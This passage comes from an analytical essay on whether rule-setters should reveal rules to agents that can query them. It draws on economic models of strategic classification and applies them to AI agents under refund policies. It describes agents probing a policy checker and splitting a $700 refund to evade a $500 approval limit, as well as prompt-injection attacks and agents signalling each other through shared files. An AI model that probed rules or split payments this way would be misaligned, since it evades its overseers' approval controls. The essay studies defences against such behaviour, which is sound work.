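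Someone probing the tool learns only the IRS's simplified version of the law and gets no protection if the tool answers yes. But this arrangement mostly hurts honest users, because they are the ones who rely on the answer.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) expect automated answers to become part of the law itself. They predict that lawmakers will set a general goal, such as balancing road safety against travel time, and that software will turn it into a specific instruction, or "microdirective", for each person at each moment. A driver might see a speed limit adjusted for the weather, the traffic and the driver's own experience. In Kaplow's terms, the driver would have the certainty of a rule, and the law would fit the circumstances as closely as a standard does.

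Drivers would receive these answers without asking, and each driver would see only the limit that applied to them. That would make the underlying rule harder to work out, although someone could still learn about it by giving the system false information about their circumstances. If the lawmakers' goal left out something they cared about, such as noise at night, every instruction would still leave it out.

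People might also stop checking whether the instructions made sense, much as the AI agents in Zhang, Kweon and Han's experiment tended to obey wrong verdicts.

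## Economic models of revealing or hiding a rule

Shavell's example showed that an answer can be worth its price to the person who asks and still leave everyone else worse off. Other economists, and more recently computer scientists, have modelled the governor's choice between revealing a rule and hiding it. They found that hiding a rule can work when uncertainty makes people careful, but can backfire when people who would have met the requirement guess wrong about what it is.

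### Where to post the police

A governor that can check only part of what people do must decide whether to announce which part. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) models this choice using speeding drivers. Suppose the police can patrol a share *q* of a road, the fine is *F*, and a driver gains *v* from each mile of speeding. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is *qF* on every mile, so the driver speeds everywhere if *v* is more than *qF* and nowhere if it is less. If the police announce their positions, the driver slows down on the patrolled miles (provided *v* is less than *F*) and speeds on the rest.

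In an invented example, the road is 100 miles long, the police patrol 10 of those miles, and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know which miles are patrolled, they face an expected fine of $20 for each mile they speed.

| Driver's gain per mile | Miles of speeding if positions are secret | Miles of speeding if positions are announced |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 90 |
| $30 | 100 | 90 |
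| $300 | 100 | 100 |

When the gain is $10, uncertainty alone deters the driver, which is the effect Kahan hopes unclear criminal laws will have. When the gain is $30, the threat is too weak to deter the driver on the whole road, but the police can still do so on ten miles, perhaps those nearest to schools, by announcing where they are.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know what the exam covers, so a vague standard works better for them. Pupils who find learning hard may give up if they have to study the whole syllabus, but would learn a part of it if the school announced that the exam would cover that part. A school that gives both kinds of pupil the same exam can't use the better policy for each.

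The drivers all know the speed limit but not where police enforce it. Similarly, a refund agent would know whether the rule permits a payment but not whether a person will review it. The exam is closer to a written rule with a gap, because it leaves out chapters the school wants pupils to learn.

### Hiding how performance is scored

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent who has two tasks and finds one easier, but only the agent knows which. The governor wants a balance of both. If it publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, the agent concentrates on the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published scheme of this kind gets both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if the governor offers a menu of schemes.

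They then consider a governor that writes two pay formulas, picks one at random, and doesn't tell the agent which. In an extreme version with invented numbers, one formula pays $2 per unit of work on task A and nothing for task B, and the other does the reverse. An agent that puts ten units into task A earns either $20 or nothing. An agent that puts five into each earns $10 whichever formula applies. An agent that dislikes risk will lean towards the even split.

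The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. Publishing a formula's weights can encourage gaming. *U.S. News* publishes the formula behind its ranking of American law schools, and some schools have cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test score, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment rate.

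Hiding the weights means the governor has to pay the agent more, though, to compensate for risk. An agent that finds task A somewhat easier will still do more of it, so its pay depends partly on the random choice. Ederer and colleagues show that some transparent scheme always does better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the agent minds risk too little to work on both tasks, or if the governor doesn't care much about balance. Hiding the weights does better when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very averse to risk and the governor can measure performance accurately.

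The benefit depends on the agent's dislike of risk, so it is uncertain whether the result applies to AI agents, which aren't paid. An AI agent that doesn't know how a company will judge its work might balance its effort, or it might pick one reading of the instructions and act on it.

### Tests that people can prepare for

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces its model with the example of a school that selects pupils by how many books their parents own, because studies have found that children with many books at home do better at school. Parents would soon buy books that nobody read. In the model, a governor publishes a test, and people then decide whether to change their features to pass it. They do so only if passing is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The governor wants its decisions to be right about what people were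 like before they changed anything.

A governor that anticipates the changes can publish its test and still get good results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lender wants to approve applicants with a true score of 60 or more. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and faking an extra point costs $10, so nobody will fake more than ten points. If the lender sets the bar at 60, people with true scores above 50 will reach it. If it sets the bar at 70, only people with true scores above 60 will, so the lender approves the right applicants even though everyone knows the rule. However, good borrowers with true scores between 60 and 70 have to spend up to $100 to look better than they are.

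This remedy works only if faking is hard. Splitting a refund takes an agent just one extra transaction, so if the company lowered its limit from $500 to $300, an agent determined to pay $700 without approval would make three payments instead of two.

Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable because a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its results. But they acknowledge that a governor may sometimes need secrecy to classify people well.

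### When people have to guess

A lender might try to combine the two approaches by setting the bar at 70 and keeping it secret. Suppose applicants study their friends' results and conclude that the bar is 69. Those with true scores between 60 and 69 raise their scores to 69, and those between 69 and 70 do nothing. The lender rejects them all, so every good borrower in that ten-point range misses out on a loan because the guess was one point too low. A guess of 71 does less damage. Most of the same applicants raise their scores to 71 and pass, and only those between 60 and 61 wrongly decide that the effort isn't worth it.

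Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it.

They prove that hiding the rule raises the error rate whenever the share of people whose result changes because they had to guess is more than twice the error rate under a known rule. Wrong guesses can correct some errors, for instance when an unqualified applicant falls short of the bar, but they can't correct more errors than the known rule made. If a known rule gets 5% of cases wrong and guessing changes the result for 12%, at most 5 of those 12 points are corrections. At least 7 are new errors, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

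Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations with 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Simulated applicants adjusted features such as their use of bank cards after seeing a sample of past decisions. When they saw only a few decisions, hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a known rule were rejected. When each applicant saw 4,096 decisions, the error rate was still about 4 points higher.

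Applicants with few contacts did worst. In another simulation, applicants learned only from the people around them in Prosper's social network. One applicant would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged, but the lender had rejected all but one of her neighbours, so she changed it and the lender rejected her too.

The lender in these tests used a cutoff designed for people who knew it, then hid it from them. A lender that could predict people's guesses could set a better cutoff, and the price of opacity can be negative, meaning that hiding the rule can help the lender. The results are a good argument against hiding a strict rule, but a weaker one against secrecy in general.

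*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a governor that keeps revising its rule. People can't see the current version, but they know all the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each version counts *γ* times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current version can multiply the governor's mistakes by about 1/(1 − *γ*), or ten if *γ* is 0.9, ignoring constants. The governor makes all these mistakes while it is still looking for the right rule. If it already had that rule and kept to it, it would make none, whether or not it published the rule.

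### Revealing part of a rule

A governor can also truthfully reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only those with at least 1.9 are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising a score by any amount costs that same amount. The governor sets the bar at 2, the best choice if everyone knows it. Everyone above 1 then raises their score to 2, including the unqualified people between 1 and 1.9, so the governor classifies only 55% of people correctly.

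Now suppose the governor says only that the bar is either 1.8 or 2, and people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. For someone with a score of 1.85, raising it to 2 costs 0.15 and adds only 0.1 to the chance of passing, so it isn't worth it. For someone at 1.95, it costs only 0.05, so it is worth it. Only the qualified people reach 2, and the governor judges everyone correctly.

The governor's statement is true, but the result depends on people falsely believing that the bar is probably 1.8. They would presumably stop believing this after seeing a few results. Saying nothing would have worked just as well in this example, because people already thought the bar was one of those two values. Partial disclosure beats silence if people start with other mistaken ideas. For example, if they also thought there was an even chance that everybody passes, going up to 2 would add only 0.05 to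 the chance of passing, and qualified people just above 1.9 wouldn't do it. The governor could fix this by ruling out that possibility.

Bank regulators face this choice in practice. The US Federal Reserve's annual stress tests estimate whether large banks would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. For years, the Fed described its models only broadly. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks choose their investments to suit the model and take risks where the model was weak.

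Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse a bank that can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate and passes the bank if the estimate is high enough. If the regulator reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank buys the asset even when it knows the asset is bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys only if

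*pu* > (1 − *p*)*c*,

where *p* is its chance of passing, *u* its gain from the asset and *c* the cost of failing the test. With an invented gain of 10 and cost of 30, the bank needs a 75% chance of passing. Secrecy therefore keeps it away from bad assets, but also from some that would have been good for society.

The regulator can reduce this second problem by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams show that if the regulator can set the passing mark freely, secrecy is always better than full disclosure. Hardt and colleagues' governor does the opposite, publishing its test and making it harder. When banks are very keen on risk, the regulator may do better still by setting a harder test and giving a hint, such as revealing whether its estimate is above or below a certain level. But if banks differ enough from one another and must all face the same passing mark, full disclosure is better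 than secrecy.

The Federal Reserve has since moved towards disclosure. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed publishing the models for its 2026 test and inviting comments on them. In September 2026 it adopted final rules under which it will seek public comment every year. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was six to one. Michael Barr, who voted against the rules, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Banking groups had sued in 2024 for more transparency, so the decision isn't strong evidence that secrecy was failing.

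Part of the dispute is about what counts as gaming. Guynn, in a paper on the Boston Fed's website, asks whether drivers who average 74.9 where the limit is 75 are gaming the limit or complying with it. They are complying if the limit marks the speed the governor thinks is safe. A bank that takes on many risks the model can't detect is different, because it passes without being any safer.

### A break-even example

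None of these models covers advance queries directly, but a simple calculation can show how much exploitation a governor could tolerate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 1,000 agents. If they can't ask about the rules, 4% of them break one by mistake. If they can ask, only 1% do. Each mistake costs $100, so asking saves

1,000 × (0.04 − 0.01) × $100 = $3,000.

The answers also reveal a gap, and a share *s* of the agents exploit it. Each agent that does so causes a cost of $1,000, for a total of $1,000,000 × *s*. Letting the agents ask is worthwhile only while *s* is below 0.3%, or three agents in 1,000.

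Making the answers more helpful would barely change this. If they prevented every mistake, the saving would rise to $4,000 and the break-even share to 0.4%. The cost of an exploited gap matters far more:

| Cost per agent that exploits the gap | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| $100 | 3% |
| $1,000 | 0.3% |
| $10,000 | 0.03% |

At $10,000, a single exploiter among the 1,000 agents causes a loss three times as large as the savings. A company can therefore afford to answer questions about small refunds even if some of its agents are untrustworthy, but for large transfers it would need to be almost certain that all of them are trustworthy.

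### What the models leave out

Repeated queries would undo some of the schemes described above. An agent in Cohen and colleagues' example could learn which bar applied by asking once whether a score of 1.9 passes. One well-chosen question would also reveal which of Ederer and colleagues' two formulas the governor had picked. Ghalme and colleagues' applicants learn from past decisions but can't choose which cases to learn from, so an agent that can submit its own cases to a policy checker should learn faster. An agent that keeps asking may also find several gaps, which would raise the $1,000 in the break-even example.

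The break-even example also assumes the company never repairs its rule. Suppose the $1,000 consists of ten improper refunds of $100, and the company notices an odd question in its log and closes the gap after the first refund. The cost per exploiter falls to $100, and the break-even share rises to 3%. Every later agent also works under a better rule, a benefit left out of the calculation. The governor in Shao and colleagues' model does revise its rule after mistakes, but it learns only from what people do, because they never ask it anything.

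The models include little about motives. Hardt and colleagues' applicants will all fake their scores if they gain from it, and Leitner and Williams' bank always wants the risky asset. Neither model includes an agent that would turn down a permitted action because the governor would object to it. A company with both kinds of agent needs to know *s*, which should count only the agents that exploit a gap because an answer revealed it. Nobody has measured this. Small tests can't settle the matter, because even 100 clean runs, as in Lim and Neo's locked-file test, can't rule out a rate ten times the break-even share. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% with the same confidence would take about 1,000 clean runs.

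Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organizations sometimes cite the risk of gaming to hide bias or poor decisions. They suggest that organizations first publish error rates by type of error and by group, because these don't help anyone game the rule. If the rates look bad, the organization would have to explain them or disclose more.

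## Conditions that can be placed on asking

In the break-even example, answering did more good than harm only while very few agents exploited the gap. A governor can improve that balance and still answer by attaching conditions to the questions, the replies or the rule itself. Most conditions also burden agents that just want to comply. No published experiment seems to have tested these conditions on a separate channel for questions, so the evidence about them comes mainly from refused actions.

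### Limiting the number of questions

A cap on the number of questions works best against an agent looking for a rare combination that the rule doesn't cover, since that search may take thousands of questions. It does little to keep a numerical limit secret, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,024. The cap also has to cover all the agents that could share what they learn, because twenty agents with 50 questions each can ask 1,000 in total.

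An honest agent with a long task may reach a cap on questions, especially if the answers give no reasons. In the LeanGuard experiment, Sankar and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3.5-2B made about 1.9 blocked attempts at each refused action when it got no reason and 1.4 when it got one. If questions followed the same pattern, a cap of 50 would cover about 26 different refused actions without reasons and 36 with them.

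*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* describes an alternative to counting questions. The system keeps a running estimate of what the asker knows and uses it to decide whether to answer the next question. Suppose the refund limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and the company wants at least 64 values to remain possible. An agent that asks about a $100 refund and gets a yes has ruled out only 99 values. Questions about smaller amounts then reveal nothing, so it can ask any number of them. An agent that halves the range with each question reaches the 64-value minimum after four answers, so the system refuses the fifth.

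The checker has to decline to answer if either possible answer would reveal too much. If it declined only when the true answer would reveal too much, declining would itself reveal that answer.

This method spares honest agents that ask many routine questions, but it fails them near the limit, where they are most likely to be unsure. The estimate will also be wrong if an agent has learned something elsewhere, such as from another agent's refusal.

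### Recording questions and reading the record

Logging the agent's questions lets the governor learn from them too, though it doesn't reduce what the agent learns. A company can't read every question, but a program could flag a yes that comes soon after a no for the same customer, as in the split refund. The company could then fix the rule before many agents had found the gap.

Records can also show where a rule is too strict. In *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, Bauer, Garriss and Reiter used records of past access to predict which permissions people were meant to have but lacked. An administrator must approve each change. A company that used its agents' questions this way would need the same safeguard, or an agent might widen its own permissions by asking for the same thing often enough.

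With people, the main drawback of scrutiny is that it discourages questions. The IRS reduces this effect by generally not alerting auditors when applicants have abandoned the plan they asked about. A company could promise not to hold a question against an agent, or the employee responsible for it, if the agent obeyed the answer. No one knows whether a log discourages AI agents at all.

The company also has to control what happens to the log, since other agents may copy refused methods they find in it. Researchers worry that training an agent against a checker can teach it to pass the check instead of serving the rule's purpose.

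### Regulating how much a refusal explains

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) describes a program, Know, for systems where permission can depend on things like the time of day or the temperature of a room, so users may not know why a request failed. Know works out how the user could get access. Before it replies, it applies a second policy, called a meta-policy, that limits how much of the access policy it may disclose.

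In *EXTree*, Chowdary and Sural (2026) measured how this kind of secrecy limits the advice a program can give after a refusal. They generated an artificial policy with 1,000 rules, hid a growing share of its conditions, and counted the refusals for which their program could still suggest a change that would get the request approved. It could do so for all refusals when 80% of the conditions were visible, 82% of refusals when 70% were visible, about half when 50% were visible, and none when 30% or fewer were visible.

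If a policy offers many ways to qualify, a governor can hide a few sensitive conditions with little loss to the explanation. If a refund rule has only one condition, the governor has no other route to suggest, so hiding that condition removes the whole explanation.

The smallest change that would get a request approved may be one the governor would rather not suggest. For a refused $700 refund, that change is to lower the amount to $500, but the agent could then split the payment by refunding the other $200 separately. Both programs assign a penalty to each possible change, so a company could mark the amount as fixed and have the checker suggest asking for approval instead.

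*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to more and less informative refusals. It used 70 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read.

| Reply to a refused call | Agent still finished the user's task | Agent received at least one more refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The condition that failed | 50% | 56% |
| "Tool call denied" | 33% | 70% |
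| No message | 35% | 77% |

These percentages cover only the runs with a refusal, apparently between 30 and 50 in each row, so chance could explain the difference in finished tasks. No attack succeeded when the agent received full reasons. But the attackers wrote their instructions in advance and couldn't adapt them to the replies, so this is weak evidence about probing.

Vague refusals can also lead people to weaken the rule. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators handle complaints about denied access. In many of the cases where administrators granted too much access, they did so through trial and error, which Xu et al. attribute partly to uninformative error messages.

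Less detailed answers hide the structure of a rule better than they hide a number, since an agent can find a $500 limit by asking about different amounts and getting only yes or no. They are most useful for protecting facts about other people, such as a fraud investigation. Even then, the checker has to give the same vague reply for several kinds of refusal, or the lack of an explanation would reveal the investigation.

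### Requiring a real task

Tax authorities require anyone who asks for a ruling to have a real transaction and state a business reason, under penalty of perjury. An AI agent faces no such penalty, and a language model can write a plausible purpose for any question. Requiring a stated purpose therefore protects a company only if the checker can compare it with a record that the agent didn't write, such as an open complaint. That comparison rules out questions about invented customers and limits the agent to as many questions as its real cases allow.

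MetaPermit and Sapien apply a similar test to actions. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but Eve has planted a note telling the agent to pay her instead. In MetaPermit, a language model judges whether Alice's request justifies the recipient, and a fixed rule blocks the payment if it doesn't. If Alice instead asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, Sapien can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then let it pay only a sender and an amount on that list.

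The protection can reduce the number of tasks agents complete and slow them down. With the model Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the share of successful attacks from 26% to zero, but agents completed 50% of their users' tasks under attack, compared with 62% without a defence. Tiffany and colleagues report a smaller loss for Sapien, between one and five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depending on the model. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, Sapien raised the average time from 548 to 679 seconds, mostly because it has to write a policy for each task.

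If questions were restricted, an honest agent couldn't prepare for a case that hadn't come up yet. It also might not be able to compare several options for the same customer.

The requirement also does not restrict an agent that has a real task, such as the agent that plans to split a refund for a customer who is owed $700.

### Sending the agent to a person

For the $700 refund, "ask a supervisor" is a more accurate answer than yes or no. It gives an honest agent a way to proceed and brings in someone who may notice a problem the written rule doesn't cover.

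The reply to an agent's query should probably be an instruction, not a hint. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied agents whose search tool could refuse a request, and measured how often they then declined to answer instead of guessing. Two agents that generally heeded refusals declined in 79.5% of cases after a bare refusal and 83.7% after an explained one. A direct instruction worked even better, while a soft warning raised the rate by only about five points, to 29.2%. This fits the earlier tests with files that agents couldn't edit, where agents stopped using workarounds only when instructed to stop and report the problem.

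The extra work falls mainly on supervisors. If a company handles 2,000 refunds a day and refers 5% of them, supervisors have 100 cases to review, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. Anthropic's testers became worse at spotting dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so each unnecessary referral may make the others less useful.

Each request should also include any earlier refusals, as an application for a tax ruling must. Otherwise an agent could keep asking until it found a lenient supervisor.

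### Rules on totals and sequences

A company can catch the split refund by changing what its limit measures. Let *a* be the proposed refund and *t* the amount already refunded on the same order. The checker allows the payment without approval only if

*a* + *t* ≤ 500.

The first $350 refund passes because *t* is zero. The second brings the sum to $700, so the checker refers it to a supervisor. Unlike a daily cap for each customer, this rule doesn't block two $300 refunds on separate orders, but it depends on accurate records of which order each payment belongs to.

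Raghav and colleagues propose a more general version, in which the checker considers a record of past behaviour and updates it after each decision. In one of their sample rules, an agent needs approval to write to a shared file if more than five users or programs have written to it within a day, others have read what they wrote, and nobody has declared the file a place for collaboration. Each write may be harmless, but together they suggest that agents are using the file to send each other messages. The rule would also apply to a popular spreadsheet that nobody had declared collaborative.

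Rules of this kind need more record-keeping, because an auditor can't reproduce a decision without knowing what the record contained at the time. The answers may also reveal what others have done. If an agent asks about a $300 refund and gets a no, it can infer that someone has already refunded more than $200 on that order.

The company could also require agents to describe the whole plan in one question, much as the IRS ordinarily rules only on a whole transaction. Otherwise, an agent that asks separately about two $350 payments before making either gets a yes both times, because the total paid is still zero. The requirement helps honest agents too, because before they promise the customer the second payment, they learn that it needs approval.

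### False and random answers

A governor could also make its answers less reliable. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* mentions "noising", or adding random errors, as an existing way to limit what people learn from queries. This can work for statistics, where a small error may not matter, but an answer about permission is either right or wrong.

Suppose the checker gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The information in each answer falls from one bit to

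1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

With these errors, a probing agent needs roughly 10/0.53, or 19, questions instead of ten to find one limit among 1,024, while an honest agent that asks once gets a wrong answer one time in ten. Many agents would act on that answer, since Zhang, Kweon and Han found that agents tend to obey wrong verdicts.

A false no from the checker would reward agents for disregarding its answers, because an agent that obeys fails to pay a legitimate refund, while one that tries anyway succeeds. A false yes leads an honest agent to promise a payment that the enforcement point will then block.

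Advance rulings from a public authority are valuable because people can rely on them, so deliberately false answers would defeat their purpose. A company may have no duty to tell its software the truth, but employees and customers act on what the agent tells them, so a false answer to the agent also deceives them.

Random reviews let a governor create uncertainty without lying. For example, it can announce that refunds of up to $500 go through and that a person will examine some of them afterwards, without revealing which ones. It can also openly decline to answer certain kinds of questions.

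### Telling an honest question from a probe

Two agents might each ask about a $350 refund a minute after the checker refused one for $700. One has persuaded the customer to accept half, and the other plans to issue two $350 refunds. Their questions are identical, so the governor can't tell the agents apart by the wording.

A longer record is more informative because it can show amounts that close in on a limit and questions that never lead to an action, both of which suggest probing. But honest agents planning a task may also ask about many things they don't end up doing, and they often run into refusals. Sapien blocked an average of 2.16 actions per Toolathlon task even though nobody was attacking the agents, so an alarm set to go off after two refusals would flag a lot of ordinary work. Giving reasons for refusals should help, because agents that know why a call failed repeat it less often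 and so are less likely to look like they are probing.

Even an accurate alarm will mostly flag honest agents if probing is rare. Suppose that 1% of a hypothetical 10,000 sessions involve probing, and the alarm catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 probing sessions and 495 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 |

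Only 15% of the flagged sessions involve probing. At ten minutes per review, finding 90 probes takes about 98 hours. Blocking flagged agents automatically would shut out 495 honest ones. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share of correct flags to about 65%, so reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last ten probes.

The response to an alarm should therefore be mild at first, such as reviewing the agent's next few payments. A company can also check how many probes its alarm misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions. Raghav and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their proposal for handling financial crime. They warn against treating an unreviewed case as an innocent one, and they set aside a random sample of cases in which the system doesn't intervene.

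Some protections don't require the governor to guess at motives. For example, a limit on the total for each order sends the second $350 to a supervisor whatever the agent intended.

### Finding the gaps first

A governor can also look for gaps before its agents do. It can read the whole rule, ask its own checker unlimited questions and invent as many customers as it likes, all without moving any money. A cap on agents' questions gives it more time to do this.

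A good time to check the rules is when one of them changes. Margrave, a program described in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis*, compares two versions of an access policy. It can show an administrator which requests were denied before and are now allowed, so that fixing one leak doesn't create another.

Raghav and colleagues suggest replaying records of past actions through a draft policy. This can reveal actions that no rule covers and possible routes around the enforcement point, but only among things that agents have already tried. To find others, they propose having agents search for ways to violate a stated requirement, such as "no customer receives more than $500 on one order without review". They haven't tested either proposal.

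*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposes software that would read a draft law, regulation or court opinion and look for ways to combine it with existing law to reduce tax. One of its examples is a 1974 IRS ruling that looked unfavourable to taxpayers. The accounting firm PwC later combined the ruling with another provision in a plan for bringing foreign profits home tax-free, and the IRS revoked it in 2006. The software might have flagged that combination in 1974.

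Testing a new legal text is much easier than searching all the old ones. If there are 100,000 texts and a scheme needs two of them, a new text creates 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing texts form about five billion. This is also a reason to test each new refund rule before any agent can ask about it.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on 36 known tax strategies, giving them the relevant law, the starting facts and the goal of each. An expert judged the strategy from OpenAI's o1-preview workable in 11 cases and the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet workable in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, although the researchers said it would probably lose in court (TaxProf Blog, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, 2026). Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably find more.

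Models were worse at rejecting strategies that don't work. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy had to fail, and three newer models still called between 12 and 20 of them viable. An expert would therefore have to check the output. Van Durme and colleagues worry more about missed strategies than false alarms, because tax lawyers are good at recognizing an implausible scheme but bad at foreseeing a plausible one.

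Another approach is to translate the law into code and let simulated taxpayers search it for profitable moves, as the prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) does. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that the translation is costly. A company whose refund rules are already in code could skip that step.

Such a search can find only actions that the written rule permits, and someone still has to decide which of them the governor would object to. The results could also help people who want to exploit the gaps. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 strategies, partly to avoid helping researchers who work for taxpayers, and shared the full set with researchers at the IRS. A company would likewise have to keep its agents from seeing its list of gaps until it had closed them.

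### The conditions compared

| Condition | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on questions | Slows the search for rare gaps | Honest agents with long tasks run out |
| Logging and review | Shows the governor gaps and rules that are too strict | Takes reviewers' time and may discourage questions |
| Less detailed refusals | Protects other people's data and the rule's structure | Agents repeat refused actions more often |
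| A real task | Stops questions about invented cases | Agents can't plan ahead |
| "Ask a person" | Gives honest agents a way forward | Supervisors may become careless |
| Rules on totals or sequences | Catches the split refund, whatever the motive | Needs more records and may block harmless combinations |
| False or random answers | Makes probing somewhat slower | Misleads honest agents and destroys trust |
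| Testing the rules first | Closes gaps before agents find them | Takes expert time and will miss some gaps |
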